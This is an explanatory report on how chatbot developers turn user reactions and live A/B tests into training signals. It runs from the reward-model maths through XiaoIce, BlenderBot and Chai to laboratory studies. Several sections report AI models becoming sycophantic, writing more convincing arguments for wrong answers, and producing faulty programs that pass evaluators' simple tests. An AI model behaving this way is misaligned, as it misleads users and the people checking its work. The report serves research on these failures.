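# User feedback and live A/B tests as training signals for AI models

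## How a user's reaction becomes a change in the model

Companies that run AI chatbots collect users' reactions. A user may click a thumbs-up under an answer, pick the better of two answers, rewrite a question that went badly, or come back the next day. Product teams have long used this kind of data to decide which version of a product to release. Some AI companies now also train models on it, so that the next version produces more of what users reacted well to in the last one. OpenAI did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update, and researchers at Meta did it with heart emoji in work published that year.

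If users' likes and dislikes affect only sales, a flattering model may earn its maker more money, but someone at the company has to build it and decide to sell it. Once a model is trained to get likes and avoid dislikes, training can produce flattery or accuracy without anyone having chosen it, depending on which one users reward.

### Post-training

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues a text rather than answering a question. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only this first training, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet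 gambling act and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. This further training, called post-training, shapes how a model answers and behaves.

The classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good answers (about 10,000 in the early recipes) and trains the model to predict them token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. But writing ideal answers is slow, and as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So in the second stage the developer asks people to compare answers (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this) and trains a second model, the reward model,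 to predict their judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

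Current training recipes use many more rounds and add rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, but they keep the same order. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT updates as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then reinforcement learning with reward signals from various sources. The company chooses those signals based on factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

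In the classic recipe, paid raters compare answers using written guidelines. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) object that these raters may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They therefore train an additional reward model on users' own reactions, such as heart emoji. A user-signal reward is a reward signal that comes from users' reactions.

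### Three kinds of data

An explicit rating is a deliberate reaction to one response, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Its meaning is fairly clear, but users give few ratings. They may also share more than they realise when they rate a response. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stores the whole conversation for up to five years after such a click, removes the link to the user's ID, and may also train on it.

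Behavioural signals are reactions that the company infers from what users do. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. Lambert adds asking for a new answer and closing the tab. Every session leaves some of these signals, so the data is plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone who closes the tab may have found the answer or given up, and someone who keeps chatting may be enjoying the conversation or still trying to get a usable reply.

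In a side-by-side comparison, one user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This holds the user, the prompt and the moment fixed, but the choice is still noisy. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, in which the two answers are so similar in content that a choice between them means little. He also notes that some developers train future models on these choices, while others use them only to evaluate models against each other; the user sees the same interface in both cases.

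### From reactions to a score

For pairs, the usual method goes back to a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the response the user chose and $y_r$ for the one the user rejected. The probability of that choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

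Training then minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the user's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's.

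A thumbs-up has no partner to compare it with. For labels of this kind developers train a classifier, a method that *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sets beside the pairwise one. The label $s$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, $p$ is the predicted probability of a 1, and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{yes/no}} = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

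Only the first term counts for a thumbs-up, and it shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, while only the second counts for a thumbs-down, and it shrinks as $p$ approaches 0. Users don't click a "no" with heart reactions, so Han and colleagues label every response without a heart as a 0, which treats the lack of a reaction as negative feedback.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining responses 1 or 0. A reward model trained on these labels with the yes/no loss ranked pairs with accuracy only 3% below that of a model trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. This is encouraging, but I would be cautious about relying on it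 for a product, because the labels still came from people who had seen two answers to the same question. Users who click thumbs up or down have seen only one answer, and their mood after the conversation may affect their rating.

Suppose romantic role-play draws more thumbs-ups than requests for images, however good the responses are. A reward model can then lower its yes/no loss by recognising the topic instead of the quality of the answer. This shortcut doesn't lower the pairwise loss, because both responses answer the same prompt, so any bonus for the topic appears in both scores and cancels. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a Meta paper on chatbots in live use, reports this shortcut. It also reports that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and that they often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and reward the concrete answer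 that follows it.

### The training objective and one thumbs-up

Reinforcement learning looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, developers include it in the reward for each response, which becomes $r - \beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A response that the model now produces more often than it used to loses some of its reward, and $\beta$ sets how much.

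The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert describes models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave those tokens high scores. Over-optimisation means training past the point where performance on the real goal stops improving. The penalty delays this but doesn't remove the cause.

In a toy example with invented numbers, both models have a single weight each. The language model can give only two replies to a user's business plan, one warm and one plain, each with a probability of 50%.

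1. The user gets the warm reply and clicks thumbs-up. The company stores the prompt, the reply and the label 1.
2. The reward model has one weight, $a = 0$, which it multiplies by 1 for a warm reply and by 0 for a plain one. It therefore predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.5 for both. The error on the stored example is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. With a step size of 0.2 the weight rises to 0.1, and the prediction for warm replies rises to $\sigma(0.1) = 0.525$.
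3. The language model now writes one reply of each kind to a new prompt. The rewards are 0.525 and 0.5, with an average of 0.5125, so the warm reply lies 0.0125 above the average and the plain one 0.0125 below it.
4. The language model's weight $\theta$ starts at 0 and gives the warm reply a probability of $\sigma(\theta)$. The update multiplies each reply's distance from the average by the slope of its log-probability, which is $+0.5$ for the warm reply and $-0.5$ for the plain one. Both products are $+0.00625$. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ becomes 0.00625 and the probability of a warm reply becomes 50.16%.

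The drift penalty had no effect because the model had not yet changed. One click shifted the model's behaviour by about a sixth of a percentage point for every later user, not only the one who clicked. Real step sizes are far smaller, and the effect of a real click is lost in an average over a large dataset.

Suppose that after many clicks the reward model assigns 0.6 to warm replies and 0.5 to plain ones, and that the model starts out equally likely to give either. The objective is maximized when each reply's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to total 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the warm reply ends up at 62%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it ends up at 88%, where the reward minus the penalty is 0.572 for both replies and shifting more probability to either would not improve the objective. A modest difference in how often people click can therefore become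 a strong tendency in the model, depending on the value of $\beta$ the developer sets.

### Several rewards at once

Few developers would train a chatbot on user approval alone. The simplest way to combine it with other goals is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3$$

Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of $r_1$, helpfulness as raters judge it, $r_2$, safety, and $r_3$, the predicted reaction of users. A candid reply scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 on these, and a flattering one scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the candid reply has the higher total, 0.83 to 0.69. If only the third weight changes, to 0.1, the candid reply is still ahead, 0.86 to 0.78. At 0.3, the flattering reply is ahead, 0.96 to 0.92. The order switches when the third weight is about 0.23, even though the other two rewards stay the same.

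Han and colleagues used those weights to divide training effort between three separate tasks, whereas the formula adds up three scores for one response. Each task had one goal, with its own reward model and set of prompts. They still call this linear mixing, and the goals competed in much the same way, since more optimisation for hearts left less for helpfulness and safety. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of its reward. A signal that varies between 0 and 10 will dominate one that varies between 0 and 1 unless the developer first puts them on a common scale.

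OpenAI reports that its April 2025 update added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with other changes, including to memory and to the freshness of the data. The company believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests) in check. Rewards can also be combined in other ways. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), on a search model for the social platform RedNote, compares a linear sum of rewards with what it calls gated aggregation. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only on the condition that the helpfulness score stays high, which would stop high approval from making up for a bad answer, but they left this for future work.

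### Choosing a version and changing one

An A/B test uses the same reactions to compare finished versions of the model. The company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares averages, such as thumbs-ups per message or retention, the share of users who come back after a stated time. On RedNote, users were assigned by hashing their IDs and sorting the results into buckets. Detecting a change in a rare reaction takes a large test. If one message in a thousand gets a heart and each version receives a million prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045 percentage points, so the heart rate has to change by roughly 9% to stand out from the noise.

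An A/B test does not itself change the model's weights. The developer can use it only to choose among behaviours they have already produced, whereas a reward based on user signals acts on every response the model writes during training and can lead to behaviours no one had thought of. This mechanical difference underlies the measured comparison with ordinary customer choice later in the report.

Users' reactions can also affect a model's weights indirectly. *CharacterFlywheel* describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the chat. These models agreed well with the main reward model in a small study, but the developers judged them too easy to exploit as direct rewards. They instead use them as additional scores in rejection sampling, where the language model writes several candidate responses and the best-ranked ones become examples for fine-tuning.

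A company can use the same signal both to train a model and to evaluate it. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. For the April 2025 update, it had also used thumbs ratings as a reward in training. Han and colleagues use heart reactions in three ways. The predicted heart rate is a reward during training. Its average over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, along with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, can block a new model's release. The actual heart rate measures success in the live test. The paper's evidence that the predicted rate forecasts the actual one comes from models not optimised for hearts, so it may not hold for a model trained to score well on that prediction.

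The live test catches a model that has learned to exploit a quirk of the reward model, because the company sees that the predicted reactions went up and the real ones did not. But if people click the heart on warm answers that are wrong, training produces more of those answers, the live test records more hearts, and the new version passes.

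## Web experiments and companion chatbots, to 2023

Web companies learned well before companion chatbots that a worse product can pass a live test. By 2012, Amazon, Microsoft, eBay, Facebook and Google all used A/B tests to make product decisions. Staff intuition was a poor substitute, since only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. But a test with a bad metric can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which two important metrics improved when the product got worse.

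During one experiment at Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing (2013) reported on its blog that experiments quite often shifted revenue unintentionally, but by 1%. Users who didn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. Bing's executives had set share of all web queries and revenue per search as top goals, so a naive reading of the test would have favored keeping the bug.

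To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A test can't measure the number of users, because the company decides how many see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that users are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, assuming that satisfied users come back more often.

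Companies could take a long time to notice this kind of mistake. Linden (2012), a former Amazon employee, recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests there and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads hurt customers' happiness and revenue in the long run. Still, Bing and Amazon used these metrics only to choose between finished versions, and anyone who looked at Bing's broken page could see what was wrong with it.

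### Conversation length as a goal

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. By July 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries, counting everyone who had subscribed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of conversation turns per session. This resembles queries per session, which was an ambiguous measure at Bing. But a companion has no task to finish, so a long conversation is more plausibly a good sign. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the August 2016 version and stayed there. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's user study.

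Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot could game this metric with bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which can prolong a conversation. They therefore averaged it over one to six months of use, reasoning that few people would return to a bot that kept doing this. The long average penalizes tricks that bore users, but not ones they enjoy.

The goal also shaped the training data. XiaoIce collected many candidate replies to each message, most of them from its own past conversations, and a ranking model scored them. Microsoft trained this model on replies labeled from 0 to 2. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, a 1 that it would keep the conversation going, and a 2 that it would delight the user and drive the conversation on. In one published example, the user has a stomach ache. A reply saying that exercise is healthy gets a 0, one asking whether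 the user has been drinking hot water gets a 1, and one inviting the user to chat as a distraction gets a 2.

People assigned the labels for text replies. Microsoft computed the labels for comments on users' photos from its logs, and whether a comment got a 1 or a 2 depended on how often users had followed it up. By 2018, a mass-market chatbot was already training on behavioural signals, using a dataset of 28 million images with six comments each.

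The longest text conversation on record with XiaoIce ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents the long sessions and the high average as evidence of XiaoIce's value in users' daily lives, but Zhou and colleagues warned that users might become addicted. The team had optimised for long conversations, so they added a 30-minute timeout to each session, outside the metric, to protect users' health.

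### Thumbs from the public

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States to collect conversations and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for training a successor. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) says the training would happen in successive large batches and the live model would not update as people used it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, BlenderBot 3x.

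About 30% of the people who talked to the bot were adversarial, meaning that they tried to provoke it or sent it toxic messages. The criterion was rough, since it counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. A small advertising trial before the launch had drawn far fewer such conversations. After the press coverage, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. Events that have little to do with the model can therefore affect who supplies the feedback.

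Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages. The crowdworkers judged 89.7% of the messages that users had given a thumbs-up to be good, against 82.5% of the messages with no feedback. The thumbs-downs were harder to trust, because crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, or with 46% of those marked as inappropriate.

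The team then trained reward models on both kinds of data. A model trained on the public's 94,428 thumbs ratings matched the crowdworkers' labels on 80.7% of test messages. To filter out trolls, the team compared each user's ratings with the predictions of a model trained on other data, and dropped users whose ratings differed from them too often. This raised the accuracy to 82.0%, though the method can't distinguish trolls from honest users with unusual tastes. A model trained on 22,928 crowdworker judgements, about a quarter as many, reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered thumbs ratings raised this to 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworker data because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, so any real difference between their preferences and users' preferences counts as an error.

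With the reward model, the team could label every message the bot had sent instead of only the few that users had rated. The team trained the new chatbot on the good messages by supervised fine-tuning and on the bad ones with the Cringe loss, which compares each token of a bad message with a likely alternative from the model and makes the bad token less probable. The updated model then wrote new replies, the reward model labelled them, and training continued. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. On the public website, the share of replies with a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47% and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%, although this comparison is based on only 957 conversations.

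The crowdworkers' comparison used only conversations that were safe up to that point. In tests on a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, training on the reward model's labels did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. It rose above 99% only when the team added examples that taught the bot to change the subject in unsafe conversations, and counterexamples that taught it not to do so in safe ones.

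### Labels from ordinary use

Meta collected its 94,428 thumbs ratings in three and a half months. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures, had far more data because it didn't need users to rate anything. It reported over 70 million chatbot replies a day. Users rated about 1% of these, but they asked for a new version of 20%, which gave 14 million signals a day. Another 6 million came from the points where conversations ended.

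Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, turned this behaviour into labels automatically. The first kind of label depends on where the conversation stopped. If the chatbot gave $T$ replies in total, reply number $i$ gets the label

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > T-K \end{cases}$$

With $K = 2$, the rule labels the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation good and the last two bad, even if the user left for an unrelated reason. The second kind of label is 0 if the user asked for a new version of the reply and 1 otherwise. A third kind uses star ratings. The label that did best for retention combined the first two, counting a reply as good only if the user carried on and had not asked for another version.

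The reward model was a small language model, GPT-2, with an added layer that outputs the probability of a 1. A later version read the last 256 tokens of the conversation. The training data came from a set of 50 million partial conversations. Training on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times as large added about 5.

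Chai did not use these scores to train the chatbot. It used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes $N$ candidate replies to the same message and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

Best-of-N leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, so it can't produce a reply that the chatbot would never have written. It can still greatly change what users see. If a fifth of the candidates end with a question, and the reward model always scores those higher, users will see a reply ending with a question 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with sixteen. One advantage over training on the same scores is that all the candidates answer the same message, so a bonus for popular topics makes little difference to the choice.

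Computing time grows with $N$. Going from 4 candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but Chai used 4 for most of its tests because of the cost and the delay. When the team added a one-second delay, conversations got 3% shorter.

The chatbot in the tests was GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. Irvine and colleagues report that the reward model increased the average length of conversations by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%, in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users. Both figures are relative gains, so a rise in retention from 10% to 13% would count as 30%, and the paper doesn't give the absolute rates. The paper is an unfinished company preprint, with an "X" still in place of some numbers.

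### Conversation length in place of retention

Chai cared most about day-30 retention, the share of new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Measuring it takes a month, during which each group has to keep the same chatbot, so users given a bad one have a worse experience. Conversation length could be measured in about twelve hours. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating talk to it longer and come back more often. They normally ran the month-long test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length.

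One of their own experiments casts doubt on this assumption. It compared three reward models over thirty days, each with a different kind of label, against the same chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
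| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that chose among the three models by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention the least. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and each retention figure has an uncertainty of about 4.5 points. The 70% gain in length and the 30% gain in retention come from different experiments, although the abstract states that the first translates into the second. The model with the 30% gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

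The average also leaves out very long conversations, the kind that worried XiaoIce's developers. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations can dominate an average, so Irvine and colleagues made theirs more stable by counting only conversations of up to 100 messages. But if a new reward model lengthens someone's conversation from 90 messages to 900, that conversation drops out of the average.

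Nor does either metric show why users stay. They may be enjoying a story, or they may find it hard to stop, and both raise length and retention. Star ratings come closer to asking users what they thought, and a reward model trained to predict the top rating lengthened conversations by just 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. (The top rating was a weak label, though, since 84% of rated replies got it.)

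Irvine and colleagues saw best-of-N as a step towards reinforcement learning. They also planned a "data fly-wheel", a forerunner of the retraining loops that companies described in 2025 and 2026. Chai would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. Those conversations would come from users who had stayed after seeing replies that the previous reward model had picked.

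## Laboratory warnings about training on approval, 2022 to 2024

Irvine and colleagues planned to retrain a chatbot repeatedly on what kept its users talking. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities ran laboratory tests of how training on approval affects a language model. Their warnings were public before OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### The rise and fall of the true score

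In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgements to provide a true score would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

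The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. $a$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $b$ sets how soon the proxy's errors make it fall. For best-of-n sampling, the curve is a parabola. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, drops to 0.75 at $d = 3$, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, where the selected reply is no better than a random one. A distance of 2 means picking from about 150 candidates, and a distance of 3 means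 picking from about 22,000. The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly and returns to zero at 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it predicted the decline well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not change the gold score at any given distance from that model. It worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

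The fall in the true score must have a cause other than random error in the proxy, such as the proxy failing on responses unlike any in its training data. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high-scoring responses would partly mean choosing ones that scored high by luck. The true score would then rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would still rise.

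Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

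In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so the curve doesn't cover cases where people approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them. In those cases, a reward model that predicts approval more accurately rewards those answers more reliably.

### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it. They often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem, even when they could name the right poet. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

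Human feedback had helped train all five models, so the team examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

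Sharma and colleagues then compiled 266 common misconceptions and had the reward model behind Claude 2 score replies to a user who believed one. It scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, since the team had selected each from 4,096 candidates.

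Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't necessarily hold the mistaken belief themselves. A user who does hold it has an extra reason to like the reply that confirms it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Whether training on preference data encourages flattery therefore depends on the prompt.

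### When training amplifies agreement

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the users' wrong answers and misattributions. During reinforcement learning, the model repeated more misattributions and adjusted its feedback more to what the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only source of it.

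Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the reward makes it worse. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their argument starts from the formula in the first section, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Write $p$ for the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it, and $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ for the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting replies. The share of agreeing replies after training, $p'$, then satisfies

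$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$. If training is light, meaning that $\beta$ is large, agreement grows when agreeing replies have a higher ordinary average score than corrections. A model that almost always corrects the user initially changes little, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

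When training is heavier, a few very high scores can determine the outcome. Suppose half the replies agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing replies, nine in ten score 0.4 and one in ten scores 1, for an average of 0.46. Training with $\beta = 1$ slightly reduces the share of agreeing replies, to 49.5%, but heavier training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises it to 64%.

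A reward model learns to favour agreement from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If it can match people's choices exactly, it gives agreeing replies the higher average score when the average log-odds of their winning is above zero. Agreeing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative and corrections score higher on average.

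Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall.

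Shapira and colleagues also expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, as when a user gives a thumbs-up, because that person may share the mistake. They did not test this conjecture.

The proposed remedy is to subtract $\beta\log(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}})$ from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief, whenever this number is positive. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, the deduction is 0.11. This deduction keeps agreement at its starting level while changing the rest of the training result as little as possible. But the developer needs a detector that can recognise even implied agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

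### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to check a model's work from before and after training. In one task, a model read a long story, answered a question about it and argued for its answer. The team used two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and the team rewarded the model if they passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

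The team paid 35 experienced readers to check the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After training, the models were correct only slightly more often, but people approved of their work more often.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
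|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

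Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this proves. They found that the code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with a reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

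Chandna and colleagues reran only this set-up, and they didn't repeat the test on people. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code truncated only about a third of those prompts. The story result still supports a narrower claim than the original, that a model trained on approval when it can't find the right answer gets better at defending wrong ones. Something similar could happen in a product whenever users rate answers that neither they nor the reward model can check.

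### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's question, so a model can learn only what works on raters in general. When users rate their own conversations, the text contains clues about the rater. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would teach a model to exploit those clues. The paper focused on gameable feedback, which is positive feedback that a model can obtain by harmful or deceptive means.

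They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and repeated the same steps many times:

1. The current model talks to simulated users. Each conversation starts from one of about 130,000 situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10. The conversation's score is the average of these ratings.
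3. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The rest get no label, much as most real users don't click anything.
4. The model trains on the labelled replies, and the updated version holds the next set of conversations.

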